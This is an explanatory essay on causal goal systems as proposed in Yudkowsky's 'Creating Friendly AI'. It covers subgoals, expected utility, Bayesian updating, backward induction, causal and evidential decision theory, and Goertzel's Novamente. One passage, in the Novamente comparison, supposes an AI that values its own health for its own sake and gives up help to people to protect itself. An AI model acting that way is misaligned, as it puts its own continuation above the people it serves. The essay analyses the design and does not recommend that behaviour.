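# Causal goal systems: AI designs in which the desirability of outcomes flows backward along predicted causes

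## What is a causal goal system, and where does the idea come from?

A causal goal system is a way of organising an artificial agent's goals. Its designers pick a few outcomes that have value in themselves. Any other outcome is valuable only because the agent predicts that it will lead to something that already has value. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) named the design in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* and proposed building a benevolent AI on it. The underlying idea is much older, and ordinary plans already have this structure.

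Yudkowsky's example is a trip to work. A commuter opens the car door to get into the car, gets into the car to drive to work, drives to work to do her job, and does her job to make money. If, for simplicity, we assume that money is the only thing she values for itself, then money is her *final goal*, which Yudkowsky calls a *supergoal*. The earlier steps are *subgoals*, which matter to her only because of what she expects to follow from them. Each step is connected to the next by a *predictive link*, which is a belief, held with some probability, that one event causes another. The *desirability* of a state or an action is its value to her, given her final goals and these predictions.

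If she loses her keys, she can't open the car door, so driving no longer leads to the office and she takes the train instead. She values the same things as before, and only her beliefs about how to get them have changed. If the office closes for a holiday, opening the car door, driving and taking the train all become pointless at once. In Yudkowsky's example of the same point, a mind that desires a wet sponge and knows about water will put the sponge in water. If it instead falsely believes that fire makes sponges wet, it will set the sponge on fire.

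A causal goal system needs a *world model*, a set of beliefs about how states and actions lead to later states. Steering towards an outcome is not enough. A thermostat that cools the house at 74 degrees and heats it at 72 keeps the temperature near 73, which Yudkowsky counts as goal-oriented behaviour, but it makes no predictions. If someone leaves a window open, shutting it would help, but nothing in the thermostat could make shutting the window a goal.

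Yudkowsky defines a causal goal system as one in which "desirability backpropagates along predictive links". If A is desirable and the agent predicts that B will lead to A, then B inherits desirability from A. B keeps this desirability only while A stays desirable and the agent still expects B to lead to A.

A *cleanly causal* goal system meets a stricter condition, which is that an observer could describe all of it as final goals, beliefs and decisions. A subgoal in such a system is just a belief about what leads to something the agent values. For an agent that values pay, "get to the office" is the belief that getting to the office leads to pay. Desirability then has a single meaning, for which Yudkowsky coins the word "leads-to-supergoal-ness". If a commuter still felt drawn to the office on a day when going there would earn her nothing, she would have a source of value besides her final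 goals, beliefs and decisions, and her goal system would not be cleanly causal. Yudkowsky calls the human arrangement a "godawful mess", and most people are presumably like this commuter.

Subgoals are only predictions, but they save an agent work. Yudkowsky argues that an agent with enough computing power could drop its subgoals and predict how far each possible action would fulfil its final goals. No real agent can do this, so real agents store intermediate results. For example, only winning counts in chess, but IBM's chess program Deep Blue scored positions by counting pieces and checking strategic features, because even a program that examined a billion moves a second could not follow every line of play to the end of the game.

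The stored results can mislead. Yudkowsky imagines a builder who needs one more block for the top of a tower and takes it from the bottom. The action fits the subgoal "get a block", but an agent that checks its actions against the final goal will leave the block where it is.

### The problem the design was meant to solve

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001. The nearly book-length work discusses how to build an AI that benefits people and does not harm them once it can make plans in the real world, and how to keep it that way as it becomes far more capable than its makers. Yudkowsky calls this benevolent behaviour *Friendliness*.

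He set himself harsh conditions. A solution could not depend on the AI's being stupid or believing something false, since both would stop working as the AI improved. He also asked designers to assume that the AI understands its own goal system and can rewrite it, that it might go on to superintelligence within weeks or hours, and that its programmers have made basic philosophical mistakes. (The very fast rise was, in his view, the likeliest course of events as well as the prudent one to plan for.)

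Under those assumptions, a list of prohibitions looks weak, because an AI that can edit its own code can edit the list, and nothing else in its goals gives it a reason not to. Yudkowsky wanted features that the AI would restore if someone deleted them, which requires the AI to understand their purpose. He therefore proposed a causal goal system in which Friendliness is the only final goal. Self-improvement, for example, is desirable only because it leads to a more effective future AI, which will do more good if it is Friendly.

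"Friendliness does not overrule other goals", he writes, because other goals have no desirability of their own to set against it. A plan predicted to lead to nothing Friendly never becomes desirable. This is tidy, but it relies heavily on the content of the final goal and the accuracy of the predictions. An error in either directly affects what the agent does.

Yudkowsky divided the problem of building Friendly AI into three parts. *Content* is which decisions are right, *acquisition* is the AI's ability to learn this, and *structure* is whatever makes it want to learn. The causal goal system belongs to structure, which he thought was the part unique to Friendly AI. His working assumption about content was roughly that the AI should help people get what they choose for themselves and protect them from what they do not choose. Whether anyone can state such a goal well enough is a separate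 problem.

To show why one would give an AI goals rather than instructions, he imagines a planet where two political factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer and have turned that factual question into a moral cause. An AI with the goal of minimising accidents doesn't need to be told which faction is right. It can find out which side is safer, direct traffic there, and switch if the evidence changes.

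### Expected utility and Bayes' theorem

The commuter's choice between car and train calls for some way of weighing a good outcome against the chance of missing it. The standard rule is to maximise *expected utility*. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where U(*o*) is the value of the outcome, P(*o* | *a*) is its probability given the action, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

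Suppose a day's pay is worth 100, and she earns it only if she gets to work in time. Driving gets her there in time with probability 0.95 and costs 10 in fuel; the train does so with probability 0.90 and costs 4. Driving is therefore worth 90 if she arrives in time and −10 if she doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × (−10) = 85. The train's is 0.90 × 96 + 0.10 × (−4) = 86, so she takes the train. If the day's pay doubles to 200, driving scores 180 and the train 176, so she should drive. The probabilities and costs are the same, but arriving in time is now worth enough to justify the extra cost of the more reliable route.

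In his introduction to goal systems, Yudkowsky describes something close to this formula in words but does not write it out. He says a goal system should regard itself as approximating an ideal in which it makes a separate prediction of "expected supergoal fulfillment" for each possible action.

The formula takes the probabilities as given. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising them when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

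P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing it whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Yudkowsky explains the theorem with a cancer test. In his example, 1% of a population has cancer. The test misses 2% of the people who have it and wrongly gives a positive result for 10% of those who don't. Yudkowsky says that most people, including doctors, put the chance that someone who tests positive has cancer at 90%.

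It is easier to see what has gone wrong by counting heads. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have cancer and 9,900 do not. The test comes up positive for 98 of the 100, and also for 990 of the 9,900. That makes 1,088 positive results, of which 98 are real:

98 / 1,088 ≈ 9%

The positive result has raised the probability of cancer from 1% to about 9%, which is a large increase, but cancer is still unlikely. A negative result would have lowered it to 2 in 8,912, or about 0.02%. People who answer "ninety per cent" have noticed that the test rarely gives a false alarm but have forgotten how many healthy people could get one.

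How far evidence should move a belief depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is 98% to 10%, a bit under ten to one. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1%, a positive result would put the probability of cancer at about 91%.

In a causal goal system, the agent's hypotheses include its predictive links. When the agent learns that an action leads to its goal less often than it had thought, the link weakens and the action becomes less desirable, even though the goals haven't changed.

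### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that one could work out how strongly a person holds her beliefs and how much she wants different outcomes from the bets she is willing to take. Leonard Savage gave the theory its classic form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if she assigned probabilities to events and utilities to outcomes, and maximised expected utility.

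Richard Jeffrey used the word "desirability" in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) for a property of propositions. In his theory, a proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

Jeffrey's desirability differs slightly from Yudkowsky's, though. Jeffrey's measures how welcome a piece of news would be. To a farmer in a drought, a falling barometer is excellent news because it predicts rain, so "the barometer is falling" scores high. A causal goal system should not pass value from the rain to the barometer, because the falling needle does not cause the rain and lowering it would not help. Yudkowsky speaks of "predictive" links, which could include both causes and mere signs, but his phrase "leads to" and the name of the design make it fairly clear that he means causes.

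The chains of subgoals come from a different source, early AI. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that worked by *means-ends analysis*. It compared the present state with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. If it could not yet carry out that operation, it made the missing condition a new subgoal. Newell and Simon explained the method with the example of a parent who has to take a child to nursery school. The car won't start, so the parent needs a new battery, a repair shop to install it, and a telephone to call the shop.

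About ten years later, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU moved simulated blocks in response to commands typed in English. It recorded its goals, so a user could ask why it had picked up a certain block and get the parent goal as the answer. If the user kept asking why, SHRDLU would eventually answer that the user had asked it to.

Programs of this kind mostly treated a subgoal as something that either served the goal or didn't. They had no good way to represent that one route was likelier to work and another needed fewer resources. A causal goal system keeps the chain of subgoals but weighs the options as decision theory does. Yudkowsky was still wary of the resemblance to older AI, and warned readers not to mistake the boxes in his diagrams for data structures. A box labeled with a goal might stand for a whole complex of memories and abstracted experiences.

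Yudkowsky seems to have arrived at much of this without the standard vocabulary. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he restates one of his early thoughts about the problem as a claim about "a self-modifying expected utility maximizer", a phrase he had not used at the time. He says he knew the mathematics but not what other people called it, and "made up silly names" instead.

### Its later standing

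In the same 2004 text, Yudkowsky gives a new account of what Friendliness should aim at and says that his younger self did not get the theory right on the first try, "not even close".

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how in late 2002 he looked back at AI proposals he had made in 1997, realised that carrying them out would have been fatal, and stopped. He is only slightly less critical of his thinking in 2001, when he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI but did not, at gut level, believe that failure was possible. The admission is striking because *Creating Friendly AI* is full of advice to expect everything to go wrong at once.

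Yudkowsky (2008) adds in *My Bayesian Enlightenment* that in 2001 he had thought of Bayes' theorem as a neat tool and had not believed there were mathematical laws of intelligence. He later held his designs to a stricter standard, which required more than seeming like a good idea. None of his old theories met it, and he "threw them out the window".

Neither essay mentions *Creating Friendly AI* by name. Yudkowsky comes closest to judging it himself on his homepage, where he tells visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he does not share. The document is old enough to be included. Commenters in a forum thread, *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, report that he insists it is obsolete, though some still recommend it and one knows people at the institute who think it makes points found nowhere else.

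It is hard to tell from this how much of the chapter on goal systems he would still defend. He has withdrawn it as a plan for a safe AI, but he did not abandon its expected-utility reasoning, which never depended on his authority. He writes that after throwing out the old theories, he took up probability theory and decision theory and tried to extend them to agents that can reason about themselves and change their own code.

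## How does desirability travel backward from outcomes to actions?

In a causal goal system, the desirability an event inherits from a later one depends on how valuable the later event is and how much the earlier one changes its probability. Yudkowsky's introduction to goal systems gives a numerical example in which an agent chooses whether to do A. After accounting for all the consequences it expects, the agent values doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94, so it does A. The difference, 14.81, is the *differential desirability* of A.

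This gap is what A can pass back to earlier steps. Suppose that some event E has an 83% chance of bringing A about, and that A will not happen without it. E then inherits

0.83 × 14.81 ≈ 12.29

The agent gets 8.94 even if A never happens, so multiplying by 23.75 would be a mistake. The agent can expect 0.83 × 23.75 + 0.17 × 8.94 ≈ 21.23 with E and 8.94 without it, and the difference is again 12.29.

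Now suppose that B, a later goal that A serves, loses some of its value and is worth only 10. Yudkowsky recalculates the rest:

| | Before B loses value | After B loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Doing A | 23.75 | 19.00 |
| Not doing A | 8.94 | 8.94 |
| Differential desirability of A | 14.81 | 10.06 |
| Desirability of E | 12.29 | 8.35 |

E still has an 83% chance of bringing about A, so the agent has learned nothing about E itself. But if it had stored 12.29 as E's value, it would now overrate E by almost half.

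A is still worth 19 in the second column, although B is worth only 10. No link can have a probability above 1, so B can supply at most 10 of those points and at least 9 must come from somewhere else. Yudkowsky allows for this. One subgoal can serve several later goals, so desirability flows through a network in which contributions add up, and a single chain is just the simplest case. (He doesn't think a mind needs to track any of this to four figures. People manage with a rough feel for how likely and how desirable things are.)

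The example also assumes that A depends entirely on E. If A had a 30% chance of happening anyway, E would raise its probability only from 30% to 83%, and would be worth 0.53 × 14.81 ≈ 7.85. Writing D for differential desirability, the general rule for an event that matters only through A is

D(E) = [P(A | E) − P(A | not E)] × D(A)

If A is 83% likely with or without E, then E is worth nothing, however reliably A follows it.

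### Subgoals as stored results

E's 12.29 summarizes what the agent expects to happen later. An agent could work without such summaries, and *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a decision system that has none. It consists of a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, a function that gives each outcome a utility, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome for each action.

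Yudkowsky's example is a man whose sister has pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. She has a 90% chance of living if he gives her penicillin and a 30% chance if he doesn't. The expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so he gives her the penicillin. The system attaches no value to getting the drug into her blood or to killing the bacteria, because it does not represent those events. In the same way, it would represent throwing a rock at an apple tree as leading directly to an apple on the ground, leaving out the rock's flight. The value of subgoals, which Yudkowsky now calls *instrumental value*, has "vanished entirely".

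Instrumental value comes back when the agent has to work out the probabilities. If a plan takes ten steps and there are ten possible acts at each step, there are ten billion plans to compare. A human planner can rule out many at once. She sees that shooting herself in the foot is a bad start to almost any plan, and drops every plan that begins that way. She can also work backward. If a state B tends to lead to C however she gets to B, she can first settle how to get from B to C and then look for a way to reach B. This gives B instrumental value, but only as "an aid to the efficient computation of plans", and Yudkowsky says she should discard that value wherever B doesn't lead to C.

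Yudkowsky had held something like this view for years. Brown (1999), in *RE: Comparative AI disasters*, quotes a message in which Yudkowsky says he realised that day that goals are a "messy, rigid, and inefficient" way of caching decisions (storing them for reuse). A week before he published *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: ethics is knowable*, told a mailing list much the same, and added that subgoals save computing power but make the mind more complicated.

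If subgoals are only stored results, designers don't need to give an agent a separate final goal for every useful action. An agent built to maximise its genetic fitness would eat because starving animals leave few descendants. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* mentions people who think such an agent would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake. Yudkowsky points out that these same people get into their cars without valuing opening car doors for its own sake.

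He also uses the simple system against a familiar argument that everyone is selfish. A mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. A philosopher who thinks she cared only about her own happiness says that she must have attached great importance to the decision, and so was still pleasing herself. In the formalism, outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility, and the two are easy to confuse because both are numbers. The philosopher began with a claim about which outcomes she valued and switched to a claim about how highly she rated an action. She did rate the action highly, but that rating came from the value she placed on an outcome in which her son lived.

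### Where chaining fails

Storing value is a problem because an agent has to attach it to a description, such as "at the airport", and a description covers cases that differ. Yudkowsky noticed in 2001 that, as a result, C may usually lead to B and B may usually lead to A, even though C never leads to A.

Suppose a traveller wants to catch the last flight of the evening, which is worth 100 to her. Of every 1,000 people who reach the airport for this flight, 900 arrive in time and catch it. The other 100 come on the last train, which gets in after the plane has left. Being at the airport therefore leads to catching the flight 90% of the time, so an agent that stores values by description will give "being at the airport" a value of 90. The last train reaches the airport on 90% of evenings, so the agent will value taking it at 0.9 × 90 = 81, although its true value is 0 because everyone on it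 misses the flight.

There is also an earlier bus, which often breaks down and reaches the airport only 70% of the time. The bus is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63 by the same method. So an agent that multiplies along the chain prefers the train and is certain to miss its flight.

Probability theory shows where the multiplication goes wrong. The chance of A given C is

P(A | C) = P(B | C) × P(A | B and C) + P(not B | C) × P(A | not B and C)

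The agent used P(A | B), which is 90%, but it needed P(A | B and C), the chance of catching the flight after reaching the airport *on the last train*, which is zero. The second term is also zero, because nobody catches a flight without getting to the airport. Multiplying along a chain is safe only if, once B has happened, how it happened makes no difference to A, and C has no other way of affecting A.

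Yudkowsky argues that desirability should stop flowing backward exactly where the prediction fails. In a causal goal system, "desirable" just means leading to a final goal. Being at the airport usually does lead to one, but taking the last train doesn't become desirable just because it leads to the airport. A competent reasoner won't predict that the train leads to the flight, or will soon correct that prediction, and so won't want to take the train. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, he calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmers' term for a simplification that sometimes lets through the details it was supposed to hide. Someone who wants to drive to the supermarket wants to get into her car, but she won't rip the door off with a steam shovel, even though that would get her in.

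This is right as far as it goes, but it leaves the agent to notice the exceptions. A more systematic repair is to attach values to full states. A *state*, in this sense, is a description complete enough that knowing more about the past would not improve any prediction of the future. "At the airport before departure" and "at the airport after departure" are then separate states with separate values. The agent starts from the last possible moment, works out what each state is worth there, and moves back one step at a time, a procedure called *backward induction*. The mathematician Richard Bellman gave the rule its standard form in the 1950s:

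V_t(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{t+1}(s′) ]

Here V_t(s) is the value of being in state s at time t if the agent chooses as well as it can from then on. R(s, a) is the immediate gain, measured by the agent's final goals, from taking action a in state s. The sum is over the possible next states s′. After the last step, every state has a value of zero.

The traveller's last step is boarding. At the airport before departure she can board, so that state is worth 100. Being at the airport after departure or stuck on the way is worth 0, because she can't board. One step earlier, at home, the bus is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 and the train is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0, so she takes the bus.

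Like the desirability of a subgoal, V_t(s) is a stored number that saves the agent from looking all the way to the end each time. It is exact if the probabilities are correct, because s includes everything that matters about how the agent got there. The "max" means that V_t(s) assumes the agent will choose the best actions from s onward. Being outside a pharmacy that sells penicillin, for example, is valuable only if the brother will go in and buy it.

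Bellman's equation also shows how something can be a final goal, with a value of its own, even if an agent would give it up because of what comes after. Yudkowsky supposes that saving the sister's life would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her brother would then not give her the penicillin, which raises the question of whether her life was ever a final goal, since he wanted it only on condition that nothing terrible followed. Yudkowsky's simple formalism treats her recovery and the destruction of the Earth as one combined outcome with a single utility. Bellman's equation counts them separately, so her recovery still adds its full value to R, and the black hole later adds an enormous negative value.

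The same equation underlies much of *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring reward. *Re: ethics is knowable* (2001), a post in the June 2001 mailing-list thread, had already made the connection. It treats subgoals as the local goals, such as going through a particular door, that a learner's policy sets up as it maximises value, and it finds no contradiction with Yudkowsky's account. The two are consistent, at least in how they pass value back. But the number of full states grows so quickly with the detail of the description that real agents can rarely list them all, so they have to go back to descriptions that leak.

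### Causes and signs

All these formulas contain a probability that something happens given an action, and there are two ways to read it. The two readings give very different results for the farmer in a drought, who is glad to see his barometer fall.

Suppose rain is worth 100 to him, and it rains on 30 days in every 100. The needle is low on 25 of the 100 days, and it rains on 20 of those, or 80%. It rains on 10 of the other 75 days, or about 13%. The rule for E then gives a low needle a differential desirability of about (0.80 − 0.13) × 100 = 67. Opening the case and forcing the needle down would leave the chance of rain at 30%, even though the figure of 67 makes it seem an excellent idea.

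The 80% comes from *conditioning*. He looks only at the days on which the needle was low and counts how many were wet. What he needs is the effect of *intervening*, which means setting the needle himself whatever the air pressure happens to be. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two apart:

P(rain | needle low) = 0.80

P(rain | do(needle low)) = 0.30

Low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the rain. When the farmer forces the needle down, he breaks its connection with the pressure, and the pressure stays as it was. A causal goal system should therefore calculate

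EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

This is the earlier formula for expected utility with one symbol added. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* omits that symbol from the probability, but Yudkowsky writes about the consequences that follow an action, which suggests that he means the causal reading.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that "only a hypothesis of direct causation suffices" to pass desirability back. The agent must believe that the world with the action is more likely to lead to the goal than the world without it. Otherwise the action has no differential desirability. It isn't enough for one event to be a good predictor of the other. "Direct" seems meant to exclude cases like the barometer, in which two events share a cause. It can't be meant to exclude intermediate steps, since his own examples include many of them.

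The next year, Yudkowsky (2002) went further in *Re: A causes B means A always comes before B* and explained causation partly by its use in planning. He asked the reader to imagine a background so constant that an agent would waste computing power by attending to it. If A is sufficient for B against that background, the agent can achieve B by carrying out A as a subgoal. He first wrote "necessary and sufficient", then withdrew "necessary". The correction was needed because striking a match is a good way to light a stove even when a lighter would also work. Pushing the needle down is not sufficient for rain against any ordinary background.

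The barometer is still useful to the farmer. If he sees that the needle is low, he may decide not to spend money on irrigation that day. Looking at the barometer is an action, and it inherits some value because it causes him to learn something that improves his next decision, even though the needle's position inherits none.

### The evidential reply

Some philosophers think conditioning is the right method. On their view, called *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the action it would most like to learn it had performed. Jeffrey's theory is the classic version.

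Evidential decision theorists have a good answer to the barometer example. The farmer knows that he is about to push the needle with his finger, and the 80% figure describes days on which air pressure moved it. When a finger moves it, a low reading is no evidence about the weather, so the probability of rain given that he pushes it down is 30%. An evidential decision theorist who conditions on everything he knows will therefore leave the needle alone too. The example shows that an agent can go wrong by conditioning on too little, but it doesn't show that an agent has to think about causes.

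Separating the two theories requires a case in which the correlation remains after the agent accounts for everything it knows about its own choice. The standard case is *Newcomb's problem*, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already studied you, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Suppose its predictions are right 99% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

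Conditioning on the choice gives

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

so the evidential decision theorist takes one box. The predictor doesn't even need to be very good. Taking one box has the higher figure whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%.

A *causal decision theorist* points out that the predictor has already acted. Let q be the probability that the million is already there. Nothing you do now can change q. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

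Evidential theorists reply that people who reason in this way nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take one box nearly always leave with a million. If rational choice is meant to get people what they want, this looks bad for the causal theory. The causal theorist can't dismiss the correlation as the farmer dismissed the barometer's, because the prediction nearly always matches the choice, however carefully the chooser reasons. Causal theorists usually answer that the predictor has decided to reward a certain kind of person. Someone who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty could not have got the million by taking only that box, because she would have left with nothing.

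Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem. A causal goal system as Yudkowsky defined it in 2001 takes both. Taking only the opaque box does not cause the money to be in it, so no desirability flows from the million to that choice. Yudkowsky later argued for taking one box. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) he proposed that an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its own decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside the predictor's model of the agent. The agent then takes only the opaque box, because its choice and the prediction depend on the same computation. If he is right, desirability should flow along more than physical causation whenever others can predict the agent closely.

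This probably matters little for ordinary planning. When a commuter chooses between a car and a train, nobody has filled a box based on a prediction of her choice, so the causal rule gives her the right answer. The rule is also easier to apply, because she doesn't have to ask what her choice reveals about herself.

### Value that spreads by association

Conditioning at least requires an agent to get its probabilities right. A cruder design lets value spread from a desired thing to whatever resembles it or tends to occur with it. Yudkowsky calls this an associative or *spreading-activation* goal system. Things that gain value this way keep it even if valuing them turns out to serve no purpose.

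He compares an associative system with a causal one by imagining an AI whose goal is to hear a loud noise. The AI has a camera, a microphone and a computer monitor that it can switch on and off. During a thunderstorm one night, it observes that bright flashes come a few seconds before loud noises. The causal system forms the hypothesis that flashes cause noise, tries flashing the monitor and hears nothing. After a few failures, it loses confidence in the hypothesis and stops. The associative system acquires a "fondness" for flashes and keeps flashing the monitor despite the silence.

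Designs made of linked nodes were fairly common at the time. *Virtual Mind*, a set of notes from 1999, describes a mind as a set of nodes, some built in and others created through experience, each with a level of activation. A system like this doesn't have to behave as foolishly as the AI with the monitor. But a link between two nodes can mean that one causes the other or merely that they often occur together. If value flows equally along both kinds of link, the system will make the farmer's mistake.

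The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was building a more elaborate system of nodes and links, called Novamente. He had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", but did not adopt its goal system. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002) explains that Novamente represents goals as nodes that receive activation, with no built-in hierarchy among them. Goertzel thought its designers could still imitate Yudkowsky's arrangement by constantly feeding activation to a node called MaximizeFriendliness and encouraging the system to form "inheritance links" from its other goals to that node. Novamente would then keep trying to represent its other goals as subgoals of Friendliness.

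Two months later, an essay on the morality of AI (Goertzel, 2002) described the system's motivation in more detail. Novamente contains a PleasureNode, a rough equivalent of the signals that carry pleasure in the brain, and the system's simplest goal is to increase this node's satisfaction. Over the long term that is difficult, so the system has to create many subgoals, some with no obvious connection to pleasure. The programmers wire the node to respond when Novamente creates new patterns, has a diverse stock of them, or preserves old ones that have been valuable to it. They can't wire it to respond to human happiness, because a young system can't yet recognise it. Goertzel planned for teachers to raise the pleasure level directly whenever the system was around happy people.

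In the same essay, Goertzel calls Yudkowsky's value hierarchy artificial. He bases this criticism on the *dual network*, a theory of mind he had developed during the 1990s. In this theory, minds combine a hierarchy, where more abstract concepts largely control the more specific ones beneath them, with a *heterarchy*, a web whose parts influence one another without any ranking. Basic values strengthen the values derived from them and are also strengthened by them. Yudkowsky puts something specific, being good to humans, at the top and derives broad aims from it, such as creating new ideas. Goertzel accepts hierarchy in general but thinks this one is upside down. He wants the broad values at the top, with the system learning kindness to humans under their guidance, partly because he expects a self-modifying AI to discard any other arrangement.

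Yudkowsky's case against association was nearly a year old by then, and he had not written it with Novamente in mind. He offered three "strong claims" as a challenge to readers. The first is that a causal goal system naturally produces many useful behaviours that would take special effort in an associative one. The second is that designers could build any feature of an associative system equally well into a cleanly causal system devoted to Friendliness. The third is that the causal system never needs significantly more computing, which he put at no more than 1% extra time if its designers do their job well. He gave no proof of any of them. When he answered Goertzel directly in May 2002, in *Re: supergoal stability*, Yudkowsky (2002) objected that Goertzel was treating a mind that chooses how to improve itself as if it were something like the weather. He did not discuss association or the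 order of values.

The flashing monitor example supports the first claim well. If an agent's value doesn't depend on its predictions, nothing stops it from repeating an action that has failed. But the example isn't evidence against Novamente in particular, because a system that looks for subgoals that will raise its long-term pleasure is predicting effects, whatever the form of its links. The inheritance links are more doubtful. Goertzel's post doesn't define them, but the name suggests that they mean "is a kind of", where Yudkowsky's links mean "leads to". Comforting someone is a kind of kindness, so it can fairly inherit the value of kindness. But if partial resemblance is enough for inheritance, things that look kind and do no good can inherit that value too.

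The second claim is weaker than it sounds. Yudkowsky says that if programmers can't find a natural justification for a behaviour they want, they can tell the AI, as a bare fact, that the behaviour eventually leads to Friendliness. That would let a causal system copy almost anything. But he also insists that whatever programmers tell the AI must be true if it is to last, so the claim covers only the features of an associative system that serve the final goal. A designer who wanted an AI to be curious *whether or not* curiosity helped anyone could not get this from a cleanly causal system without deceiving it. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that no designer of a Friendly AI should want that.

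Goertzel offers some evidence on the third claim. He reports that his early prototypes needed a basic goal of keeping themselves healthy, because a primitive system has to know at once that using up all its memory is bad. It can't wait until it has worked out that a crash would eventually be bad for other living beings. This is a fair point about what simple systems can derive for themselves, but programmers could solve the problem without a second final goal by storing the conclusion as a subgoal, which would take no longer to look up. The two designs would behave differently only when the goals conflict. If an urgent task would help people but damage the machine, a system that values its health for its own sake will give up some of the help to protect itself. A system that values its health only as a means will do this only if it expects to do more good later by staying in working order.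 Goertzel thinks that designers might be able to remove the basic goal once a system has matured.

Goertzel's objection about abstraction seems to confuse two kinds of order. A classification puts "life" above "human life" because it is more general, while a plan puts an end above its means, however general either is. A mother whose child has a rare disease may spend years acquiring very general knowledge of biochemistry for one very specific end. Goertzel's own examples fit this distinction better than they fit his theory. He suggests that "value and protect children" may be a basic human value, and he says that people value human life much more strongly than life in general, as a largely separate basic value. So a concrete value at the top is not as unnatural as he says. This doesn't settle whether such a value would survive repeated self-modification, and he presents his view on that as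 intuition.

A system can also balance many values without letting value spread by association. The computer scientist Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS has many goals, which can conflict. According to the chapter *Self-Organizing Process* of *A General Theory of Intelligence*, NARS uses a newly derived goal to adjust the "desire-value" of the event in question, a running measure of how desirable the event is to the system as a whole. It does not act on the goal immediately, because an operation that achieves the new goal might wreck a more important one. This resembles the case in Yudkowsky's example where A draws value from both B and something else.

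Yudkowsky has the better argument about how value should get from ends to means, but the case for association is stronger for deciding which outcomes are good in the first place. *Re: FAI and SSSM* (2002), part of an exchange with the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, sketches a system that combines association with causal prediction. The system predicts the effects of a possible new action and rates them by how well they match patterns that earlier rewards have reinforced. This rating takes the place of a written utility function. The approach would suit an aim like human happiness, which people can recognise far more easily than define. Such a system would stop flashing its monitor when no noise came, but it could still be badly wrong about what counts as a happy person.

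## What does Bayesian inference do in such a system?

A causal goal system has to learn which actions work. Yudkowsky's design does this by applying Bayes' theorem to its predictive links. Its confidence in a link rises when an action succeeds and falls when one fails. He calls this *Bayesian reinforcement*, and his main example is the AI that flashes its monitor to try to produce a loud noise.

### Learning from failure

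The AI values the noise at 100 and each flash of the monitor at -1. During the storm, it noticed that flashes come before noises and that brighter flashes are followed sooner by louder noises. It therefore believes with 80% confidence that flashes cause noise, and expects that if they do, a flash will produce the noise 95% of the time. The other possibility, which is correct, is that something else causes both.

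There is also a 1% chance that lightning will strike outside at the right moment, so the AI has a 0.95% chance of hearing a noise even if it does nothing. If flashes do cause noise, flashing the monitor raises this to 95%, a gain worth 94.05. If they don't, flashing gains nothing. Writing *p* for the AI's confidence in the hypothesis, the differential desirability of flashing is

D = 94.05 × *p* − 1

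With *p* at 80%, D is 74.24, so the AI flashes the monitor. No noise follows.

Bayes' theorem gives the new confidence, and counting cases works here as it did for the cancer test. In 80 cases out of 100 the hypothesis is true, and in 76 of those the AI would have heard a noise. That leaves the 4 cases in which the hypothesis is true but the flash happened not to work, and the 20 in which it is false. The AI's confidence falls to 4/24, or 16.7%. (Yudkowsky ignores stray lightning in this step, because the AI could recognise it by its brightness.)

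| | Confidence that flashes cause noise | Differential desirability of flashing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first flash | 80% | 74.24 |
| After one failure | 16.7% | 14.68 |
| After two failures | 0.99% | −0.07 |

Each failure divides the odds on the hypothesis by 20, taking them from 4 to 1 in favour to 5 to 1 against, and then to 100 to 1 against. The AI stops after the second failure, but it would have tried a third time with a disutility of 0.9 per flash instead of 1.

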